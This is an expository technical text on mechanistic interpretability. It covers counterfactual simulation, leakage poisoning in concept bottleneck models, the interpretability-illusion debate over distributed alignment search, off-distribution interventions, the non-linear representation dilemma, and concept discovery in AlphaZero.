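The scale is AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a randomly drawn input that the model got right than to one that it got wrong, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC-ROC depends only on the ranking, it doesn't measure how often the swaps succeed. A method could reach 1 even if only 30% of swaps succeeded for each input that the model got right, as long as a smaller share succeeded for every input that it got wrong.

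Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with several alternatives. The simplest is a confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to its own output. Another is a correctness probe, which they train on familiar inputs to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe can take any part of the hidden state as input, including the subspace that DAS found. In value probing, their second new method, they train a classifier to predict the variable's value (for instance, "first" or "second") from that subspace, and use the classifier's certainty as the score.

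When they replaced common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. These are the AUC-ROC values before and after the change:

| Method | Familiar names | Poets' names |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score (best version) | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Correctness probe on the background | 0.737 | 0.541 |
| Correctness probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.822 | 0.607 |
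| Correctness probe on the position subspace | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Value probing on the position subspace | 0.804 | 0.611 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Counterfactual simulation performed almost as well as before. It would rank a wrong answer about the poets above a right one about three times in a thousand, compared with more than 200 times for the best confidence score. DAS had seen none of these names when it learned the subspace, so this is good evidence that the subspace encodes position in general, not just for English names. Value probing used the same subspace and did much worse, which suggests that a classifier can label a value as unusual even when it has its normal effect on the rest of the network.

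Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts, and it raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the earlier baselines. Another experiment varied the size of the shift on the city task. The prompt contained two worked examples with cities from the same country, and the model then had to place a city from somewhere else. Its accuracy was 89% with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. The best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed almost the same, at 0.932 and 0.931. The extra work of counterfactual simulation therefore gained nothing on the easiest version, but it helped as the model made more mistakes.

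### Robust and non-robust features

Huang and colleagues call a feature robust if it still predicts correctness after the inputs shift. They trained probes at many layers and tokens, and many of these probes predicted correctness well on familiar inputs. Only a few did so on shifted inputs, and these were at the places where swapping hidden states changed the model's answer.

The price task gives a clear example of a feature that is not robust. A probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 on familiar inputs, as high as any method in the comparison, but 0.627 when the currency symbol changed. A researcher who saw only the first score would have had no reason to doubt the probe. The last token was more robust in the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks, but in those tasks DAS also found the variable at the last token.

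The pattern has exceptions. When Huang and colleagues rephrased the prompt of the name task, a probe on the background scored 0.749 and one on the position subspace only 0.665, so the part of the hidden state outside the hypothesised program predicted better. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets as balanced or not, with examples that left the rule ambiguous. Attention patterns, which show how strongly a network draws on each earlier token, were enough to predict how the networks would behave on new kinds of strings, without any intervention. This is a toy task, but it is a counterexample to the view that only interventions can explain a model's behaviour. The finding of Huang and colleagues is better read as a strong tendency. Features that the model uses are more likely to stay predictive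 when the inputs change, and swaps are a good way to find them.

### When the mechanism is a poor guide

Counterfactual simulation can only check the variables in the program, so it is weaker when the program omits most of the model's computation. The multiple-choice questions range from international law to abstract algebra and share only their format. The program describes how the model picks a position and then outputs its label, but not how it finds the answer. On familiar questions, the method scored 0.785, slightly below the confidence score's 0.810. With the distracting option it was ahead, but only by 0.810 to 0.770. On the rephrased Harry Potter prompts, where researchers also know only part of the mechanism, it scored 0.772 and the best confidence score was 0.739. That gap is smaller than the variation between repetitions of the experiment.

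A high IIA does not guarantee good predictions either. Among the subspaces that Huang and colleagues compared, those with higher IIA generally had higher AUC-ROC, but this relationship broke down as IIA approached 100%. Some subspaces in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of correctness under shift. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because the model computes these values easily whether or not its final answer is right. In the Toronto example, an early layer might hold which city the question is about. Swapping in Lyon would reliably give "Paris", but the model could identify Toronto correctly and still fail to find Canada's capital. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest using AUC-ROC to choose between two subspaces with similar IIA.

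The method also requires a good deal of prior knowledge. Researchers have to know the correct answers for the familiar inputs, because both the training pairs and the bases come from inputs that the model answered correctly. They also have to propose the program. Open-ended requests, such as requests for advice, often have neither a single correct answer nor an agreed procedure for reaching one. *Inside-Out*, a 2026 paper on transformers that process images, removes part of this requirement by deriving measures of performance under shift from a model's circuit, the network of causal connections between its internal representations. These measures need no labels for the new data.

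### Correcting concepts on noisy images

In a concept bottleneck model, a person can supply a concept's new value directly instead of copying it from another run. Suppose the model has to identify a bird's species and has missed its black wings. An expert can set "black wings" to 1, and the model recomputes the species from the corrected list of concepts. This also tests the concept, because if the "black wings" entry represents black wings, correcting it should bring the model closer to the right species. Corrections should be especially useful on poor images, such as a noisy X-ray that a radiologist can read but the model can't.

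In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to such corrections when the inputs shift. One of their tasks uses photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as the colour of the nape. They trained the models on clean photographs and tested them on clean and noisy ones. To add the noise, they set a small random share of the colour values to the maximum or minimum. They corrected a growing share of the concepts, in randomly chosen groups. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so no ornithologist took part.

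The table shows the percentage of birds that two of the models each identified correctly. The first is a plain bottleneck, which predicts the species from the listed concepts alone. The second has a side channel that carries further information from the image to the answer.

| Concept groups corrected | Plain, clean images | Plain, noisy images | Side channel, clean images | Side channel, noisy images |
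|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 14.4 | 71.8 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 38.3 | 76.3 | 9.8 |
| 40% | 90.4 | 77.6 | 80.6 | 18.7 |
| 60% | 95.4 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 28.6 |
| 80% | 97.3 | 96.6 | 86.3 | 40.6 |
| All | 98.0 | 98.0 | 88.1 | 50.3 |

With every concept corrected, noise did not change the plain bottleneck's accuracy but lowered the other model's by almost 38 percentage points. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also built the two models differently, so it is better to compare the second model with a version of it without the side channel. That version was about 84% accurate on both clean and noisy images once all concepts were correct. Adding the side channel therefore raised accuracy by about 4 points on clean images and lowered it by more than 30 on noisy ones.

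### Leakage poisoning

Side channels exist because lists of concepts are rarely complete. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, the plain bottleneck identified 56% of clean images without any corrections, compared with 71% for an ordinary network and 74% for a concept embedding model. The concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers rather than one number, so it can also carry information that the concept's name doesn't cover, which is called leakage.

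To see why corrections fail, compare what they do in the two designs. In a plain bottleneck, correcting "black wings" sets its entry to 1, whatever the image looks like. Once all concepts are correct, a clean and a noisy photograph of the same bird produce the same list, and therefore the same answer. A concept embedding model computes two vectors from the image $x$ for each concept $i$, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present:

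$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\, c_i^{+}(x) + (1 - \hat p_i)\, c_i^{-}(x).$$

Correcting "black wings" sets $\hat p_i$ to 1 and leaves the vector $c_i^{+}(x)$, which still depends on the image. On a clean photograph, this vector may contain useful extra information, such as the colour of the legs. On a noisy one, that information is distorted, and the expert can't correct it because it has no name. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect leakage poisoning. They also plotted the bottleneck's values in two dimensions after correcting every concept, and clean and noisy images still formed separate groups.

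In language-model terminology, the concept is not localised. Tests on clean images would hardly reveal this, because the extra information helps on those images and every round of corrections raises accuracy.

The experiment probably overstates how much a real expert could recover. In the bird data, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, which earlier researchers set by majority vote. A full set of corrections therefore comes close to telling the model the species, which helps explain the 98% for the plain bottleneck. An expert looking at a photograph can judge only what is visible, and a wing may be out of view. The overstatement affects the absolute numbers more than the comparison between the models, since both received the same corrections.

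### Limiting the leak

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard to balance the benefit of leakage against the harm. After someone corrects some of the concepts, the model should perform at least as well as an ideal classifier given only those corrected concepts. A model below this standard would perform better if it ignored the image.

Their own design, MixCEM (Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model), tries to meet the standard by letting extra information through only when the model seems sure of what it sees. Each concept has a fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent", which are the same for all images. The model adds an image-specific part $r_i(x)$ to each, scaled by its certainty about the concept:

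$$c_i^{\pm}(x) = \bar c_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that here runs from 0 to 1. If the model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.99, $H$ is about 0.08 and 92% of the image-specific part gets through. At a probability of 0.9, about half gets through, and at 0.5, none does. The design relies on the observation that concept predictions were much less certain on noisy images than on clean ones. During training, the model also has to predict the species from the fixed vectors and the correct concepts alone, and the image-specific part is sometimes removed at random, so the model learns to predict the species without that part. A final step adjusts the predicted probabilities to better match how often the model is right.

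On clean images without corrections, MixCEM was at worst about 2 percentage points less accurate than the best concept-based model. On noisy images with corrections, it improved on the concept embedding model by up to about 48%, in a task with 50 kinds of animals and only nine concepts. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reduced the images to a quarter of their size, MixCEM was up to about 20 points ahead. They also trained models to judge the sum of 11 handwritten digits, then tested them on digits from photographs of house numbers. With all available concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC-ROC was about 31 points above that of the concept embedding model, but only about 3 above that of a rival design that also uses fixed vectors. In one case, where each bird species had a typical background during training and a different one in the test, the rival identified more birds than MixCEM when both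 had the full list of concepts and no corrections.

MixCEM met the minimum standard on most tasks, but fell below it on a set of everyday objects and briefly on a set of faces. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to unreliable concept labels, which came from another AI model in the first case and from subjective human judgements in the second. When the list of concepts was incomplete, corrections did not always restore the model's accuracy on clean images. The remedy also assumes the expert can still recognise the concept. If the image is too poor for anyone to tell whether the wings are black, nobody can correct that entry, and some of the distorted information may still reach the answer.

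## When a swap succeeds for the wrong reason

The network may not use a subspace when nobody intervenes, even if swapping it works on misspelled or translated prompts, which is a harder test than familiar prompts. The values that a swap writes into the network can produce the predicted answer through a path that is normally inactive. The alignment map, which translates hidden states into the values of the hypothesised concepts, can also be flexible enough to supply the predicted answer itself.

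### A direction that matters only when swapped

Suppose a layer computes two hidden numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first tracks the concept by taking the value 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", but no later part of the network uses it. The second is 0 on every real input, but changing it would affect the answer. The network gets its answers from a path that bypasses this layer and contributes $r = 0.5$ for "yes" and $r = -0.5$ for "no". It outputs "yes" when $r + h_2$ is positive.

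Suppose the base has hidden state $(1, 0)$ and the source has $(-1, 0)$. The swap changes only this layer, so $r$ stays at the base's value of 0.5.

| What is swapped | New hidden state | $r + h_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(1, 0)$ | 0.5 | Yes |
| $h_1$ | $(-1, 0)$ | 0.5 | Yes |
| $h_2$ | $(1, 0)$ | 0.5 | Yes |
| Both numbers | $(-1, 0)$ | 0.5 | Yes |
| The direction $q = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(0, -1)$ | −0.5 | No |

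For the last row, the reading along $q$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ for the base and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for the source. The swap replaces the base's reading with the source's by adding $-\sqrt{2}\,q = (-1, -1)$ to the base. The readings differ only because of $h_1$, but the swap changes both $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the change in $h_2$ flips the answer. DAS looks for directions whose swaps give the predicted answer, so it would choose $q$.

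Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe this effect as an interpretability illusion. In their terms, $h_1$ is causally disconnected and $h_2$ is dormant. A direction that combines the two can pass a swap test because it correlates with the concept through $h_1$ and can change the output through $h_2$, even though the two are unrelated.

### The illusion in GPT-2

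The language model GPT-2 Small can find the name that occurs only once in a sentence, one of the tasks in the previous section. Wang and colleagues had worked out much of the mechanism by 2023. In layers 7 and 8, attention heads, which move information between tokens, record in the last token's hidden state whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to pick the other name.

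Layer 8 also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that expands the hidden state from 768 numbers to 3,072, transforms them and compresses the result back to 768. Wang and colleagues found that this block contributes little to the task. Because of the compression, at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions cannot affect anything that follows, so the block can contain many directions like $h_1$.

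Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for the name's position, once inside this MLP and once in the hidden state after layer 8. The source was the same sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful swap makes the model output the repeated name. They measured what share of the model's margin for the right name each swap removed. The margin averages about 3.5 in log-probability, or odds of 33 to 1. If a swap removes more than 100% of it, the model gives the wrong name a higher log-probability on average.

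| What is swapped | Margin removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's entire inner state | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the component of it that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The entire hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in that hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the component of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

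Swapping one direction inside the MLP removes almost half the margin, while swapping the entire state removes none of it, as in the example with two numbers. Most of the effect disappears without the disconnected component. The direction in the hidden state after layer 8 passes both checks, and its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS can therefore find both real and illusory structure, and its score does not distinguish between them.

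The results in the table already come from sentences with different names, objects, places and wording from the training sentences, so testing on new inputs would not have exposed the MLP direction as an illusion. The direction generalises because both of its ingredients do. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The illusion can arise whenever a concept bypasses an MLP on its way from one part of the network to another, so they expect it to be common.

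The same pattern appeared with facts in a larger model, GPT2-XL. Swapping a single MLP direction could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Removing the disconnected component eliminated this effect, and swapping the MLP's entire state had a negligible effect.

ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's weights. Hase and colleagues later found that such edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues helped explain this by showing that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention again depends on a disconnected component. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

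### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information. Geiger also co-wrote the 2024 conference version of the paper they criticise.

Wu and colleagues reply in part that the effect is small. The MLP direction flipped 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of these sentences right, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. In their own work, they report an IIA of about 85%, even on inputs unlike the training data. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the margin because several parts of the network usually share a signal, and three parts that each removed half the margin would together change the answer. The objection about size is also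 weaker for the experiments on facts, where swaps along a single direction did change answers.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects good directions. They use a small network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, so the output equals $x$. The third number carries the input, so $(0, 0, 1)$ is a good direction. The output depends only on the hidden state's reading along $(0, 2, 1)$, and the component of $(0, 0, 1)$ in that direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping $h_3$ gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along the component alone gives only 1.8. This is 20% of the full change, so by the test's standard the good direction would count as an illusion.

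The 20% depends on leaving the component at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a swap along the line through that component, which means rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect this rescaling to make the loss larger, but a direct calculation shows that it removes the loss and returns the output to 5. The illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction can matter in a network with one output. The toy network is therefore not evidence against either side, but it shows that the test can fail to detect an illusory direction and that its result has to be compared with something, as in the table for GPT-2.

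Their more general point is more convincing. Hidden states vary along many directions, and there is no reason for them not to vary along directions that later layers ignore. Even a direction that the network uses will therefore normally overlap somewhat with the ignored ones. One can also describe the small network as copying its input in two ways that partly cancel, like $x - x + x$, with the suspect direction as one of the copies. Makelov and colleagues accept this description of the small network. They admit that the GPT-2 result could also come from two real signals that cancel inside the MLP, but they think this is unlikely because the direction also appears with random weights and such exact cancellation should be rare.

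Both sides agree that a swap in the MLP can shift the answer, but they disagree about whether this reveals how the model normally reaches it. The failed swap of the whole MLP is strong evidence for Makelov and colleagues' position. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the hidden state that passes from layer to layer, because everything computed earlier for that token has to go through it. They also recommend checking separately which parts of the network write to the direction and which read it.

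### Hidden states that no input produces

In the two-number example, the swap produced $(0, -1)$, although $h_2$ is 0 on every real input. A hidden state that no natural input would produce is called off-distribution. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such states are and when they matter.

A swap can produce an unnatural hidden state even if both runs are ordinary. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$, the result is $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce some states outside the natural region, unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the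 axes.

They then measured the effect for three methods: adding the difference between two classes' average hidden states, replacing hidden states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. They compared natural and altered states by earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of states into the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two samples of natural states. They stress that this alone does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

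Some divergence is harmless. A change along a direction that no later layer uses has no effect. Divergence can also be harmless when two quantities vary together. Suppose $b$ is 3 when $a$ is high and 1 when $a$ is low, and later layers use only the sign of $b$. Copying $b = 1$ into a state with a high $a$ creates a combination that never occurs, but the sign is still positive, so the network behaves as before. This swap is a fair test of the claim that the network uses the sign of $b$.

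Divergence is pernicious, in their terms, when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that natural inputs of the relevant kind leave inactive. Their example has a hidden state of four numbers that feeds three units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),$$
$$u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The network outputs "A" when the three units add up to more than 0. Class A has two natural states, $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and class B has two, $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The first A state activates only $u_1$, the second activates only $u_2$, and the B states activate none of the units, so no natural state activates $u_3$.

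The average A state minus the average B state is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this to the first B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, for which $u_1$ and $u_2$ are 0 and $u_3$ is 0.5. The answer changes to "A" entirely because of $u_3$, which plays no part in recognising real members of A, so the change does not confirm that the difference vector encodes the class.

A hidden pathway can also cause what Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They extended the example with a third possible answer, C, and a number that depends on the context. With natural states, the network never answers "C" while this number is below 1. After the intervention, it answers "A" when the number is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. A researcher who tested only contexts where the number is below 0.75 would see a perfect swap. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting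 how far swapped states diverge from natural ones and repeating the swaps in varied contexts.

### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training objective of DAS. For each swap, they collect natural hidden states from inputs that already have the values the swapped state is supposed to have. If the swap should produce a state with country France and language English, for example, they would use inputs for which the hypothesised program gives exactly those values. The average of these states, $h_{\text{CL}}$, is the target for the swapped state $\hat h$, and the added term is the counterfactual latent loss:

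$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}}).$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the weight given to closeness to natural states. In a language model based on Llama, small values of $\varepsilon$ reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

They also trained with a modified version of the loss alone, applying it only to the subspaces for the hypothesised variables. They tested this on artificial hidden states with ten classes, two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. The earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 under ordinary DAS training, while IIA was above 99% for both. The new loss also gave better results when they learned the subspace on one group of classes and tested it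 on another. So two subspaces with almost the same IIA can differ in how well they transfer, and divergence from natural states may help to tell them apart.

The loss reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to distinguish the two. Averaging natural states also does not guarantee a natural result. In their four-number example, the average of the two A states is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. All three units are 0 for this state, so a swap that matched this target exactly would avoid the hidden pathway but would not make the network answer "A". Combining the loss with the ordinary DAS objective should limit this problem, since that objective still rewards the right answer.

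### Maps that fit any program to any network

DAS rotates the hidden state, swaps some of the new coordinates and rotates back. Any other reversible function $\phi$ could take the place of the rotation:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big((I - D)\,\phi(h_{\text{base}}) + D\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})\big),$$

where $D$ selects the coordinates assigned to the concept. A curved map might find concepts that do not lie along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens when $\phi$ can be as complex as one likes. They prove that for any program and any network there is then a map under which every interchange intervention gives the answer that the program predicts, provided that five assumptions hold:

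- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as finite texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each step of the program its own place, in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

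Such a map exists largely regardless of how the network works, because each hidden state identifies its input and the map can in effect look that input up. Swapping then creates combinations of coordinates that never occur otherwise, and $\phi^{-1}$ can send each of them to any hidden state, including one that leads to the answer the program predicts. For a Toronto base and a Lyon source, that would be a state that produces "Paris", whether or not the model represents countries. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

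The theorem does not show that anyone could find such maps, so the researchers trained some, using reversible neural networks as $\phi$. They repeated the task in which a network must determine whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal. In a trained network, rotations worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which would suggest that the two intermediate results are easy to locate early on but not later. With the more flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent location of a concept can therefore depend on which maps a researcher allows. Even in networks with random weights, which have not learned to compare anything, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%, though this is less impressive on a task with only two possible answers than it would be on one with many.

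Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on finding the name that occurs only once, with the order of the names as the hypothesised variable. With flexible maps, IIA was 100% at every size before training, when the weights were still random. Only the two larger sizes ever learn the task. The 100% score on untrained models goes beyond what the theorem guarantees, because the theorem assumes that the network solves the task. Wu and colleagues had written that an IIA of 100% makes a program a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions performed. That may be true as a statement about control, but here models that cannot do the task get the same score.

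Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The largest model starts to learn the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map achieved almost perfect IIA throughout training, even at the start. A four-layer map did too, apart from a dip at step 1,000, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA tracked the model's accuracy on the task. This suggests that training moves the information into a form that simpler maps can use, which the IIA of a single flexible map would not show.

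Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss concepts that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they can find any concept. They have no agreed rule for trading a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers working on probes had the same problem with flexible classifiers and never fully solved it.

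### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest fix is to allow only rotations, as DAS does. The theorem then no longer applies, and the Pythia results suggest that success with rotations depends more on what the model has learned. Another reason to favour rotations is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so it can directly use information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues, in their essay on computational explanation, write that nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model uses and encodes non-linearly.

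Most researchers have looked for concepts with linear tools. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols and stored each symbol's position in a vector's size instead of its direction. A rotation cannot separate such codes, so a linear swap can fail even when the concept is present. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because of their Pythia results, but say they cannot formally justify this. Their linear maps sometimes achieved a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

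Linearity does not prevent the failures described earlier either. The illusory direction in GPT-2 and the intervention that activated the hidden unit $u_3$ both came from linear methods.

### Requiring the map to work on unseen inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They connect it to an old philosophical argument that almost any object carries out almost any computation if we may match physical states to computational ones freely. In their view, a network implements a program, in a minimal sense, whenever some map lets a researcher control the network in the program's terms, though whether this explains anything is a separate question.

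They illustrate the gap with the task of comparing two pairs. Suppose a system computes whether the first pair is equal, then works out the final answer directly from all four items, without separately computing whether the second pair is equal. One can still recover the second result from the final answer and the first result, so a suitable translation presents the system as if it had compared the second pair. But to set the first result in this translated version, one has to rewrite the system's rule for computing its final answer, which is a much stranger operation than overwriting a number.

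Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should predict what a system does in untested cases. People usually see only a small sample of the system's behaviour, define the task loosely, and may want to know how further training will change it. If a child uses a program to compare shapes and faces, the same program should work for arrows once the child can tell up from down. Similarly, a map that really captures a network's variable should work on items it was not fitted to.

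The maps in the Pythia experiments fail this standard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA on the test names was low. The 100% IIA came from new sentences that reused the training names, so the maps had learned something about those names rather than a general way to read their order. By contrast, the subspace for name position in the counterfactual simulation experiments still worked on the names of ancient Chinese poets.

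Training reversible networks found the required maps without much trouble for every program except one, which stores the first of the four items. For that program, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues blame the limited capacity of their maps, because the item's identity seems to be present in the hidden states. Geiger and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that reversible networks could not learn the required maps.

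Whether a result generalises also depends on which unseen inputs one tests. The Pythia maps passed on new sentences but failed on new names, and there is no rule for how different the inputs must be before a pass counts. Even testing on very different inputs leaves one error undetected. The MLP direction in GPT-2 worked on new names and new wording because the disconnected and dormant parts were also present for those sentences.

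### Comparing with untrained networks

A researcher can also run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the scores. If the score hardly drops, it is weak evidence about what the network has learned, as with the random-label control for probes. In the Pythia experiments, this comparison would have ruled out the eight-layer map, which scored almost the same before and after training, and favoured rotations, which succeeded only in the trained model.

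An equal score doesn't settle whether the trained model uses the concept, because a map that also works on random weights is too powerful to provide evidence either way. The comparison can therefore show that a map is too flexible, but not which simpler map is right. The trained model does find the right name, and Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 suggests that it may do so by tracking the order of the names. A clear gap between the two scores shows that training created something the map can use, but that need not be the named concept. The earlier test of word entailment, where the subspace turned out to hold the identities of two words, would probably show such a gap too.

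The choice of which weights to randomise also matters. In a completely random copy of GPT-2, no head writes or reads the name's position, so the illusory MLP direction would probably have no effect there, and the researcher would wrongly take the comparison as evidence that the direction is real. Makelov and colleagues showed that it was illusory by randomising only the MLP and leaving the rest of the trained model intact. That control requires knowing which part of the network might be producing a misleading result, and for most language models nobody has mapped the mechanism as closely as Wang and colleagues did for this one task.

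## Teaching a discovered concept to chess grandmasters

If nobody can name a direction that a search has found, a swap test has no predicted output to check. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach such directions to people instead. They searched the hidden states of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and picked positions that exemplify each direction they found. Four of the world's best players then studied AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions and tried to find its moves in others. An earlier version of the study appeared in 2023 as the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

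McGrath and colleagues showed in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that probes can read many human chess concepts from the network, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. A probe needs labels, so it can find only concepts that people already have. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant, and they test this by trying to teach it to another player. This requirement differs from the ones that swap tests check, because a network could represent a property that no one can learn from examples.

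### From lines of play to a vector

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network estimates how good each move is and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and choose one line of play. Schut and colleagues look for a concept that could explain why AlphaZero chose this line over a rejected one. Such a concept applies to a plan of several moves rather than a single position.

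Let $z_t^+$ be the hidden state at some layer after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the hidden state after $t$ moves of a rejected line. The concept vector $v$ is the solution of

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The condition requires the reading along $v$ to be at least as high in the chosen line as in the rejected one, at every depth up to $T$. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, makes most of them zero. Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality when a plan aims to avoid something, such as losing a piece. They leave out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because its choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later, so fewer vectors satisfy all the conditions.

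Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. In the chosen line it is $(3, 1)$ and then $(2, 2)$, and in the rejected line it is $(1, 1)$ and then $(1, 1.5)$. The conditions as written allow $v = (0, 0)$, so a working version must exclude it, for example by requiring a difference of at least 1 between the readings. The solution is then $v = (1, 0)$, which gives readings of 3 and 2 in the chosen line and 1 and 1 in the rejected one. The second number also differs slightly between the lines, but using it would make the sum larger.

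One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 numbers, so a vast number of vectors can satisfy a handful of comparisons. The minimisation selects one of them, but it doesn't guarantee that AlphaZero computes anything with it. Many of the vectors found this way fit only the position they came from. To test whether a vector applies more widely, Schut and colleagues search for other positions in which it satisfies the same conditions, which they call prototypes. Some positions will qualify by chance. If there were ten independent comparisons, a meaningless vector would pass all of them in about one position in 1,000. In practice it would pass more often, because successive positions in a line are similar.

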